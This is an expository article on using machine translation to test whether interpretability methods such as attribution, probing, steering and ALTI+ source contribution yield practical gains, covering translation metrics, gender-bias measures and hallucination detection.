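# Machine translation as a test of whether interpretability findings improve real outcomes

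## How translation models work and what can be read from inside them

Machine translation uses computers to translate text from one natural language into another. Most of it is now done by neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose parameters, millions or billions of adjustable numbers, are learned from examples. Nobody writes its rules by hand or can simply read them off the finished parameters. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside such networks. The field has grown quickly, but some of its researchers worry that little of the work has had practical effect. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) partly blame incentives, because researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer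 who flagged the work as insufficiently actionable.

Translation lets researchers trace a finding from inside a model to the text a reader receives. This requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### From source sentence to translation

Take the German sentence "Das Zimmer ist klein", which means "The room is small". A neural model builds the English sentence one word at a time. (Strictly, it works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but in a sentence this short the difference hardly matters.)

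Until large language models took over part of the field, almost every neural translation system was an encoder-decoder, the design that Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation*, review. The encoder turns each of the four German words into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then recomputes the vectors so that each one also reflects the words around it. The decoder starts from a marker for the beginning of a sentence. It takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, with more weight on the source words most relevant to the next step; this weighting is called attention. A final layer converts the result into a probability for every word in the English vocabulary. Suppose "The" comes out on top with 0.8. The system adds "The" to the decoder's input and repeats the calculation, which gives "room" at 0.9, "is" at 0.9, "small" at 0.6, and at last a marker for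 the end of the sentence. The probability of the whole translation $y$ given the source $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Greedy search picks the most probable word at each step. Many systems instead use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and drops the least probable ones at each step. In training, developers adjust the model's parameters to make the human translations in a large collection of sentence pairs as probable as possible.

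Each step in the formula depends on the source $x$ and the words already generated, $y_{<t}$. This makes one of the worst kinds of error possible, because a decoder can rely on the earlier words and keep producing fluent English with hardly any input from the source. For example, after "The staff were very", the word "friendly" is a good guess in a hotel review whatever the German sentence was about.

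A prompted large language model has no separate encoder. The source sentence is part of the prompt, and the model continues that text word by word. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) uses several prompt formats. One states the task and names the two languages, then gives the source sentence after "Q", with the translation to follow after "A". Another gives no instruction, only five solved examples in the same format. In either case, the model then produces "The", "room", "is" and "small" in turn, each with its probability, as an encoder-decoder model does. A system trained just on German-English pairs can only produce English, but a language model has to infer from the prompt both that it should translate and which language to translate into. Output in the wrong language is among its most common failures, for example a correct translation into French ("La chambre est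 petite") when the prompt called for English.

### Layers, heads and vectors

Nearly all current models of both types are Transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the architecture as a running sum. Every word position has a vector, and the network passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and hands it on. Two parts of the layer do the adding: a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position by itself. A single head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes the following to position $i$:

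$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1}\, W_{OV}^{l,h}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at an earlier position $j$, the weight $a_{i,j}$ sets how much the head takes from that position, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ sets what information it takes and in what form. When the model is about to produce "small", one head may take nearly everything from the position of "klein" while another takes from "is". In an encoder-decoder, some of the decoder's heads take from the encoder's vectors for the source, and others from the vectors for the English generated so far.

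This addition makes much of interpretability possible. Because the last vector is a sum of contributions, a researcher can measure how much any one component added to the score for "small", remove that contribution, or replace it with another.

### Four families of methods

Attribution gives each input word a score for how much it contributed to a given output word. The most direct method is to delete an input word and measure how the output word's probability changes. If removing "klein" makes the probability of "small" fall sharply, while removing "Das" barely moves it, "klein" gets a high score and "Das" a low one. Gradient methods estimate the same sensitivity by calculus, without a separate run for each word. Other methods, such as ALTI+, which matters later for detecting hallucinations, follow the vectors up through the layers. Adding up the scores of all the source words gives the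 source contribution, the share of a translation that comes from the source rather than from the words already generated. Researchers generally regard attention weights, which resemble attribution scores, as an unfaithful guide to what drives the output, partly because they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. Translation allows a check on attribution, because people can mark which source word corresponds to which target word. Ferrando, in *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)* (2021), gives error rates against such human alignments for German to English: 36.4% for a gradient method, 25% for attention weights corrected for vector size, and 21% for GIZA++, an older statistical aligner that does not look inside a neural network. Ferrando and colleagues also note that attribution methods often disagree with one another, and that some popular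 ones are provably unreliable at predicting what a model would do if its input changed.

Researchers use probing to find out what information the internal vectors hold. They collect the vectors at the position of "Zimmer" and of many other German nouns, label each one masculine, feminine or neuter, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector alone. High accuracy on nouns that the classifier has not seen suggests that the vectors encode grammatical gender. However, a classifier with enough capacity may learn the task for itself, so careful studies also train it on randomised labels to see how well it does when there is nothing to find. A more important limitation for practical use is that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it to translate.

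Confidence signals come from the probabilities themselves. Sequence log-probability is the average log-probability of the words in the translation:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

For the probabilities supposed above, the average log-probability is about −0.24. If the model had translated the same source as "The staff were friendly", with word probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, the average would be about −1.38, and a threshold between the two would catch the error. But models can be overconfident and give high probabilities to bad translations, so Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, also tried Monte Carlo dropout. This method runs the model several times on the same source, each time with a different random set of units switched off. The spread of the resulting scores measures uncertainty,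 and so does the variety of the resulting translations. Ten runs that all give "The room is small" or something close to it suggest less uncertainty than ten runs that give unrelated sentences. The method takes more computation because the model runs ten times instead of once.

Interventions change something inside the model so that researchers can measure the effect on its output. Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another. In an example from Lasnier and colleagues, a prompt pairs "Green" with "Vert" and "Red" with "Rouge", then gives "Yellow", and the model should answer "Jaune". If the examples are altered so that they no longer point to French, "Jaune" becomes less probable. Researchers then run the altered prompt again, but give one attention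 head the average activity it has on intact prompts. If the probability of "Jaune" recovers, that head was carrying the missing information. Steering adds a vector $v$ to the internal activity $x$ while the model generates, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Interventions give better evidence of cause than probes can, but an ablation can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, and later components sometimes compensate for the missing one and hide its importance.

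Patching is harder with whole sentences because it is unclear at which word to patch. Lasnier and colleagues chose the word where the model's predictions differed most between the intact and spoiled prompts. They mixed the languages of the example translations to remove the information about which language to write, and separately replaced the translations with random sentences in the right language to remove the link in meaning. Across 20 translation directions, recovery depended each time on only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total. The heads that mattered for language were mostly different from those that mattered for meaning.

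### Are confidence signals interpretability?

Some researchers would not count log-probabilities as interpretability, since a log-probability is part of the model's ordinary output and does not explain how the model arrived at it. The literature is divided. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, sort methods into internal and external and put sequence log-probability among the internal ones, along with source contribution. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* lists uncertainty estimates drawn from internal representations among its examples of useful interpretability. By contrast, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, treat interpretability and uncertainty quantification as two separate sources of methods.

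Whether a study's result favours interpretability can depend on which methods count as interpretability. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) compared ways of catching hallucinations, meaning translations partly or wholly unrelated to their source, without a reference translation. Sequence log-probability did best. Attention patterns that earlier work had proposed for the purpose did badly, and almost everything that one of them flagged was a correct translation. This result is a success for interpretability only if log-probability counts as part of the field. Otherwise, it shows interpretability methods doing worse than a number the model produces anyway. Sarti and colleagues found much the same for single words. In one of their datasets, with translations from English into six languages, the variance of log-probability under Monte Carlo dropout scored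 0.47 for average precision, which measures how well a signal ranks wrong words above right ones. The best signal from intermediate layers scored 0.43, and attention-based signals scored between 0.34 and 0.37, where chance was 0.34.

It makes sense to sort methods by whether they require a discovery about the model's internals. Sequence log-probability and Monte Carlo dropout do not, so they belong among the comparison methods, which are the best available ways of doing a job without such a discovery. Their successes should be counted separately from those of methods that do require one.

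### Why translation is a good test

The source text determines what a translation should say, so people have far less to disagree about when judging a translation than when judging a language model's poem, where almost anything might be acceptable. The wording can still vary. For example, "The room is small" and "The room is little" could both be acceptable translations of the same sentence.

Translation errors are also visible to anyone who can read both languages. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of a German sentence inviting hotel guests to go up to their rooms, open the windows and breathe deeply, which the model translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Professional translators can label thousands of such cases, and researchers must test any internal signal against those labels.

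People have worked on translation quality for decades, and good tools exist that don't look inside the translation model, such as trained quality estimators, models that compare the meaning of two sentences, or just a better prompt. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, interpretability researchers tend to compare their methods only with each other. That is hard to justify in translation, because these other tools are available for comparison.

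In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Groningen, *From Insights to Impact* (2025), Gabriele Sarti presents machine translation as a "prime context" for judging interpretability by its effects on users. He set out to make translation systems more transparent, controllable and useful to professional translators. His three stated objectives were to measure how models use context, to control the style of translations, and to bring findings about the models into translators' daily work and evaluate them there with the people concerned.

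### Five stages of evidence

Orgad and colleagues grade interpretability work by how concrete the proposed action is and how well anyone has tested it. For translation, it helps to use a finer grading, with five stages that a finding can reach.

1. It describes the model. As a translation gets longer, the decoder draws less on the source and more on the words already generated, a result that Ferrando reports from work by Voita, Sennrich and Titov.
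2. It predicts errors. Dale and colleagues found that an unusually low source contribution is a good sign of a fully detached hallucination, one with no support in the source at all.
3. It changes outputs when someone acts on it. By steering about 1% of the heads for language and 1% of those for meaning, Lasnier and colleagues got a model to translate without any instruction.
4. It beats the comparison method. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, built a hallucination detector from token contributions that outperformed classifiers based on quality estimation or large pre-trained models.
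5. It helps users. Translators in a study by Sarti left 15–20% fewer critical errors when they saw highlights on suspect words, some of which came from the model's own uncertainty.

A practical gain in translations, cost or human work has to be an improvement over the comparison method, not just over doing nothing. By that standard, the examples don't progress as steadily as their numbering implies. The steered model of Lasnier and colleagues translates about as well as the same model given an ordinary instruction, which takes only one line of text. Xu and colleagues beat their rivals at detecting bad translations, but detection alone doesn't improve them. The highlights in Sarti's study did help people, but highlights from a trained quality model or from human annotators helped about as much, so the finding reached the fifth stage without passing the fourth.

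## How translation outcomes are measured

Showing a practical gain in translation requires measuring it, and every common measure misses certain errors. Most measures compare a system's output with a reference translation of the same source, which is treated as the standard. Some compare the output only with the source. For the most expensive measures, professional translators mark individual errors.

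### Word and character overlap

BLEU was the field's default for years. It counts how many of the output's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences that match,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where BP is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set and usually report the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

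Suppose the reference translation of "Das Zimmer ist klein" is "The room is small". BLEU gives the outputs "The room is little" and "The room is big" the same score, even though the second means the opposite of the reference, because each matches the reference in three of four words, two of three word pairs and one of two three-word sequences.

chrF compares sequences of characters instead. It combines precision, the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. This suits languages with many word endings, because a word with the wrong ending still earns most of its credit. For gender, the same leniency is a drawback. The Italian for a male librarian, "il bibliotecario", differs from "la bibliotecaria" only in the article and the last letter.

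### Learned scores

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how people would score a translation. It takes the source, the output and the reference, and returns one number. MetricX, from Google, is similar, but lower scores are better. Both can in principle distinguish "little" from "big". COMET-QE and its successor CometKiwi don't need a reference, so they can score new text that doesn't have one.

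Learned metrics are less reliable on terrible translations because their training data contains few of them. Dale and colleagues found that neither COMET nor COMET-QE separates hallucinations from milder errors.

Errors in the reference translations can also change how metrics rank systems. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems with clean references and again with deliberately damaged ones. Swapping names in the references reversed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems under chrF, and of two or three pairs under the newer learned metrics. When the references were in the wrong language, chrF's ranking hardly changed, but the learned metrics' rankings shifted.

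### Expert error annotation

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and record its type and severity. The score is a weighted sum of the errors. If a minor error takes off one point and a major error takes off five, a translation with one major error ("big" for "small") and one minor error (a clumsy phrase) scores −6. Scales vary between datasets. In the data used in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025), English to German scores run from −25 to 0, while English to Russian scores, which a different company annotated, go up to 100 and have no lower limit.

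MQM records the type and severity of each error, so it can show whether an intervention removed the errors it targeted. However, it is slow, and human judgements are noisy. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten annotators scored 651 translations from 0 to 100, a simpler task than MQM, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points.

### How large a difference matters

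A gain of one BLEU point may mean little to readers. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) examined 6,530 pairs of systems that human raters had compared, covering 94 languages. For each size of score difference, it calculated how often the raters preferred the system with the higher score. The table gives the difference needed for three levels of agreement. It includes xCOMET, a larger relative of COMET that also marks errors.

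| Metric | 70% agreement | 80% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | never reached |
| chrF | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 |

The average figures for BLEU combine two very different cases. When one system was an improved version of the other, a gain of 2 BLEU points matched the raters' preference about 90% of the time. When different teams had built the two systems, it matched about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Most interpretability experiments compare a model with an altered copy of itself, which is the case where BLEU is more reliable. BLEU is unreliable for judging whether the altered copy beats an unrelated system.

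A score difference needs to be large enough as well as statistically significant. A larger test set lowers the p-value while leaving the score difference about the same, so a researcher with enough sentences can get a significant result for a change that nobody would notice. The thresholds may be less reliable for large language models, because almost none of the systems in this dataset were of that type.

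### Metrics and systems at WMT in 2025 and 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly competitions for translation systems, and also ranks metrics by how well they agree with its human raters. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models did well at judging whole systems, but older metrics that compare output with a reference translation did better on individual segments (short stretches of text).

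By 2026 language models were ahead of older metrics in scoring both segments and systems. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the official results for eight translation directions, averaging segment-level and system-level agreement. Gemini 3.6 Flash, judging without a reference translation, scored 0.830, compared with 0.746 for chrF, 0.736 for COMET, 0.681 for xCOMET and 0.575 for CometKiwi.

That nearly reverses the order in Kocmi and colleagues' data, where CometKiwi came first and chrF was among the weakest. The references may explain part of the change. WMT (2026) announced that any references would be machine translations either corrected by people or selected automatically, and overlap metrics may benefit from references so close to system output. Improvement in the systems is another likely reason, because it leaves smaller differences to detect. A metric that was adequate for the small German-English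 model in the hallucination studies, which was trained on 2018 data, may therefore be inadequate for a current model.

Human raters also struggle to distinguish the best systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs in WMT's 2025 human evaluation, according to *Gemini vs GPT for translation in 2026* (2026) by the translation company Lara Translate. The same model shares the top group with the human reference in the human ratings from *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026). *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found no significant differences among seven of eight systems in human scores for part of the 2024 test set.

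For newer models, *Hy-MT3* gives scores from language-model judges on 20 of the WMT26 language pairs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads with 92.6, followed by Qwen3.8-Max with 91.3, GPT-6.1-Sol and Kimi-K3.1-Pro with 89.5 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 with 89.2. The order is suspect because the two judges were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself and a Qwen model. But the same two models also led with a judge from OpenAI, at about 83.5 each against 81.7 for GPT-6.1-Sol, so bias towards the judges' own model families can't fully explain their lead.

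### Rare errors and averages

All of these comparisons use average scores, which hallucinations barely change. If a system hallucinates once in a thousand sentences, and each hallucination lowers that sentence's score by 55 COMET points, eliminating them all would raise the average by only 0.055. In the table above, even 70% agreement with human raters requires a difference of 0.35. Yet a hallucinated translation is useless to its reader, like the hotel guest who reads that the staff were friendly when the source was about opening the windows.

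Researchers therefore treat hallucinations as a detection problem. A detector gives each translation a suspicion score $s$, and people label which translations are hallucinations. ROC AUC is the probability that a random hallucination $h$ gets a higher suspicion score than a random other translation $o$:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(h) > s(o)\big)$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, though many papers multiply these scores by 100. The measure does not depend on how rare hallucinations are, which makes detectors easier to compare but can make them look more useful than they are. If 1,000 of 10,000 translations are hallucinations, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other translations raises 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones. If only 10 are hallucinations, the same detector raises 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

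Precision at 90% recall reflects the burden of checking false alarms. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches 90% of the hallucinations, then report what share of its alarms are correct. The imaginary detector's precision is 67% in the first case and less than 2% in the second. In the data that Dale and colleagues used, 323 of 3,415 translations are hallucinations. COMET has a respectable-looking AUC of 83.4 on this data, but its precision at 90% recall is 19.2%. A user would have to check roughly 1,500 translations to catch about 290 hallucinations. Precision would be lower in ordinary use, because the dataset consists of translations that at least one earlier method had flagged as suspicious.

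### When the same metric chooses and grades

Many systems generate several candidate translations and select the one that scores highest on a metric such as COMET. If researchers evaluate the output with the same metric, the score will be too high. Among twenty candidates of similar quality, some contain flaws that COMET doesn't penalize, and the system will tend to select those. The average COMET score then rises whether or not readers see any improvement.

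Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. They used a translation model to generate 20 candidates for each sentence and kept the one most similar to the others according to a chosen metric, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. For English to Chinese, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. According to the table above, raters should agree with a difference that large more than 90% of the time. But BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2 and chrF from 43.2 to 39.8.

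Grading with a different metric helps less than one might expect, because learned metrics have similar designs and training data and so tend to share weaknesses. Choosing translations with BLEURT, another learned metric, distorted COMET's scores for individual sentences in much the same way as choosing them with COMET did. Language-model judges had the same problem. The method can still be useful, since earlier studies found that people prefer translations chosen with quality metrics, but the metric overstates the gain by an unknown amount. Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select the training data. In that case, the resulting model scored better on nearly all the metrics, including BLEU and chrF.

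WMT's organisers similarly warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores may favour systems that choose their output in this way, so the human ranking takes precedence. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported that Unbabel-Tower70B came first on automatic scores, but human judges did not always rank it first.

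When a method replaces hallucinations by choosing among new candidates, it matters whether the same model also grades the results. When Dale and colleagues used one model for both, they called the result an "oracle" instead of counting it as a fair score. They also had people label a sample of the translations.

### Measuring gender errors

General quality metrics are little help in measuring gender errors, because a wrong word ending leaves most of the sentence intact. The usual test is WinoMT (Stanovsky et al., 2019), a set of 3,888 English sentences, each with a profession whose gender only a pronoun reveals. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi et al., 2026) gives the example "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books." An Italian translation should contain "la bibliotecaria". To score the translation, one program finds the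 Italian word for "librarian" and another determines its grammatical gender.

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which that gender matches the pronoun. If the software finds no gender, the sentence counts as wrong. This happened in 9% to 13% of sentences for the three language models that Manna and colleagues tested. ΔG is the score for male referents minus the score for female ones. ΔS is the score for stereotypical cases, such as a librarian who is "she", minus the score for anti-stereotypical cases, such as a librarian who is "he". Stanovsky and colleagues computed both gaps from F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, but the example below uses plain accuracy because it is easier to follow.

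Minimal pair accuracy is the share of sentence pairs, differing only in the pronoun, for which the model gets both sentences right. Prior bias is what the model does without a gender cue. To measure this, Manna and colleagues replaced the pronouns with "they" and counted how many of the gendered translations were masculine.

Suppose a test has four sentences, in which a librarian and a mechanic are each "she" once and "he" once. A model that always writes masculine forms gets both "he" sentences right and both "she" sentences wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Its minimal pair accuracy is zero, because it gets one sentence in each pair wrong. The table adds two other models that ignore the pronoun, one that always follows the stereotype and one that picks a gender at random.

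| Model | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine share without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50% | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| Random (on average) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% |

Accuracy can't distinguish these models, and either gap alone would make one of the biased models look unbiased. Real models show the same pattern in a weaker form. Llama 2, for example, had an accuracy of 48.9% but a minimal pair accuracy of only 13.1%. An intervention that raises accuracy by making feminine forms more common everywhere has not necessarily taught the model to use the pronoun, and minimal pair accuracy would show whether it had. WinoMT is also limited because its sentences follow a template, it includes only masculine and feminine genders, and it doesn't evaluate the rest of the translation.

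### What gender bias costs people

Such scores do not directly measure harm to users. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had 88 people correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Most were professional translators and 14 were high-school students. The researchers used samples of 250 sentences. One participant corrected each sentence to refer to a woman and a different participant corrected it to refer to a man, so familiarity could not speed up the second correction.

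Editing Google Translate's output into feminine versions of 250 sentences took 2 hours 27 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour 8 minutes for masculine versions. The feminine versions needed 12.7 edits per hundred words, and the masculine 4.0. The time gap was smallest when the English made the gender clear (2 hours 58 minutes against 2 hours 11 minutes) and much wider when the English left it open. In one Italian sample of the open kind, professionals changed 243 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine and 70 to make them masculine. Google Translate's output had COMET scores between 82 and 85 throughout the study, so output with a high quality score could still require a lot of extra work from anyone who needed the feminine.

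Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the financial cost. At a typical rate of €0.09 per source word, with agency discounts based on the amount of editing, correcting about 5,600 words into Italian would cost €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine, and the client pays the difference. If the agency instead pays a flat rate per word, both versions cost €177.30, and the translator isn't paid for the additional work.

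The study's automatic measure of bias was the difference between the output's BLEU scores against feminine and masculine references. It correlated only weakly with the differences in editing (−0.19) and time (−0.18). The negative sign is expected, since higher BLEU is better and more editing is worse. Editing and time correlated with each other at 0.54. These sentences all contain people whose gender the translation must express, so the average gap would be smaller in ordinary text. The weak correlations are harder to discount, particularly as DivEMT, a study of professional translators at work, also found that automatic metrics track productivity poorly.

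## Detecting hallucinations from the source's contribution

A hallucinated translation has little to do with its source, so we would expect the source to have little influence on the model as it generates the translation. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers went from measuring this influence, called the source contribution, to using it to detect hallucinations. They first needed a way to calculate it, and then real hallucinations to test it on.

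### From relevance propagation to ALTI+

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a method from computer vision, layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the predicted word and passes that score backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance $R$ among the units that fed it, and the total stays the same at every layer $l$:

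$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}$$

In the variant they used, only inputs that raised a unit's activity get a share of its relevance. Suppose a unit has relevance 0.6 and its three inputs added 3, 1 and −2 to its activity. The first input gets 0.45, the second 0.15 and the third nothing. At the end of the calculation, the shares of the source words and the words already generated together add up to 1. Most other attribution methods rank the words by importance but don't yield proportions.

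Voita and colleagues trained an English-French model on a million sentence pairs, then made it continue the beginnings of unrelated French sentences. The source contribution dropped sharply at every later position, even when the beginning was a single word. They took this as a sign that the model was starting to hallucinate.

Relevance propagation takes a lot of computation. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, proposed a cheaper method, ALTI+, which works forwards from the vectors themselves. An attention block's output at one position, $\tilde{y}$, is a sum of transformed input vectors $T(x_j)$ plus a constant. ALTI+ gives an input a large contribution $c_j$ if its transformed vector lies close to the sum:

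$$c_j = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{y} \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{y} - T(x_j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{y} \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{y} - T(x_k) \rVert_1\right)}$$

The notation $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.

Suppose a toy model with two decoder layers is translating "Guten Morgen" and has produced "Good" but not yet "morning". In the first layer, at the position of "Good", the block that attends to the source adds three vectors: (0, 1) for "Guten", (4, 3) for "Morgen" and (2, 0) for the vector the decoder already had at that position. The total is (6, 4), whose entries sum to 10. Each vector's score is 10 minus its distance from the total. "Morgen" is at a distance of 2 + 1 = 3, so it scores 7, while "Guten" scores 1 and the decoder's own vector scores 2. The contributions are therefore 0.1 for "Guten", 0.7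 for "Morgen" and 0.2 for the decoder's own vector, which makes the source share 0.8.

In the second layer, some of the source's influence arrives indirectly, through decoder vectors that absorbed source information in the first layer. Let $s_t^l$ be the share that position $t$ takes directly from the source in layer $l$, and $p_{t,j}^l$ the share it takes from decoder position $j$. The total source share $S$ is then

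$$S_t^l = s_t^l + \sum_j p_{t,j}^l\, S_j^{l-1}, \qquad S^0 = 0$$

Suppose that in the second layer "Good" takes 0.5 directly from the source, 0.4 from its own earlier vector and 0.1 from the marker that opens the sentence. Suppose also that after the first layer the source share was 0.8 for "Good" and 0.6 for the marker. The source contribution to "morning" is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.88. If every position had taken only 0.1 directly from the source in each layer, the contribution would have been 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

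ALTI+ also has to trace how the encoder mixed the source words before it can split the source share among them. In Ferrando and colleagues' German-English model, only 41% of the encoder's final vector for a word came from that word. The encoder step redistributes influence among source words without changing their total, which is all a hallucination detector needs. ALTI+ leaves out the decoder's feed-forward blocks and the final layer that turns the last vector into word probabilities, so it explains the vector behind a prediction but not why the model chose one word over another.

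Ferrando and colleagues induced hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the partial translation. They counted a hallucination when the translation scored at least 20 BLEU without the token and at most 3 with it. The source's contribution fell in these cases too. But this experiment and the one with unrelated French beginnings both altered the words already generated, so neither tested hallucinations that a model produced unprompted.

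The same study helps explain why attention weights had detected hallucinations so poorly. Decoders often put most of their attention on the marker that ends the source sentence, and earlier work had treated this as a symptom of hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues found that the marker contributes almost nothing to the output. Attention to it was high when the next word depended mainly on the translation so far, as with particles or the last piece of a split word. Heavy attention on the marker is thus a normal way for the decoder to skip the source for one step.

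### Natural hallucinations in German-English

Guerreiro and colleagues' *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* provided a dataset that made a realistic test possible. They trained a model on two-thirds of a collection of 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs and had it translate the rest. They then scored the translations with ten detection methods and, for each method, took the 250 worst-scored translations and up to 250 more from roughly the worst 5,000. Professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations. Dale and colleagues put the full pool at 1.8 million translations, while Guerreiro and colleagues give about 1.3 million after filtering out noisy pairs. Although every labelled translation had scored poorly on at least one method, 60% were correct.

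Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations in this dataset. The original paper reports 294, of which 118 are fully detached, 90 are strongly detached and 86 are oscillating, meaning that they repeat words or phrases. In one strongly detached case, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, with only the city carried over from the source. The translators treated wrong names and missing passages as separate kinds of error, not as hallucinations.

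Dale and colleagues averaged the ALTI+ source contribution over the words of each translation and flagged translations with a low average. They compared this method with sequence log-probability and several external models. LaBSE, the strongest of these models, turns sentences in many languages into vectors that lie close together when the sentences mean the same thing. Its developers trained it to rank correct translations above wrong ones. LASER is a similar model without the ranking objective. XNLI refers here to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and Dale and colleagues applied it in both directions. The table gives precision at 90% recall, in percent.

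| Method | Extra model needed | All hallucinations | Fully detached only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | no | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| ALTI+ source contribution | no | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| COMET-QE | yes | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| LASER | yes | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| XNLI | yes | 24.1 | 60.4 |
| LaBSE | yes | 25.9 | 70.3 |

ALTI+ has more than twice the precision of log-probability at detecting fully detached hallucinations. It is slightly worse than log-probability at detecting hallucinations of all kinds, and neither is of much use for that. Flagging translations at random would give a precision of 9.5%, the share of the dataset that is hallucinated. A user would have to flag about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations to catch 90% of the hallucinations with ALTI+, compared with about 1,100 with LaBSE.

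A likely reason is that the source contribution is averaged over all the words, so the faithful words keep it high when a model invents only one phrase. In an English-Spanish example from a later study by some of the same researchers, a correct translation and one with an invented phrase ("of Representatives") both have a source contribution of 0.64. The source contribution was 0.23 when the same model was given only a timestamp from a Wikipedia discussion page and produced a Spanish sentence about a social security bill.

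LaBSE does better than ALTI+ in both columns, narrowly for the fully detached cases and by a factor of two overall. A finding about the model's internals therefore produced a good detector of the worst errors, but did not beat the comparison method. However, ALTI+ doesn't need a second model that covers the languages in question, or any second model at all.

### What happens when hallucinations are rare

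These figures depend on how common hallucinations are in the test data. Earlier studies put the rate for ordinary text at between 0.2% and 2%, often with weaker models or noisier data than Guerreiro and colleagues used. Suppose the test contained ten times as many translations without hallucinations, and that the detector scored the additional ones just as it scored the existing ones. The correct alarms would stay the same and the false alarms would increase tenfold. If $p$ is the old precision, the new one is

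$$p' = \frac{p}{p + 10\,(1-p)}$$

For ALTI+ on fully detached hallucinations, this gives 0.674 / (0.674 + 3.26), or about 17%. LaBSE would fall from 70.3% to 19%, and log-probability from 31% to 4%. Someone checking ALTI+'s alarms would then find about five correct or merely flawed translations for every hallucination.

Detection may be easier on unscreened text than this calculation suggests. The correct translations in the dataset are unusual because detection methods had flagged them as suspicious. Correct translations of ordinary sentences probably have a higher source contribution and so cause fewer false alarms. The calculation is therefore more a reason to doubt that the 67.4% figure would hold in real use than a forecast.

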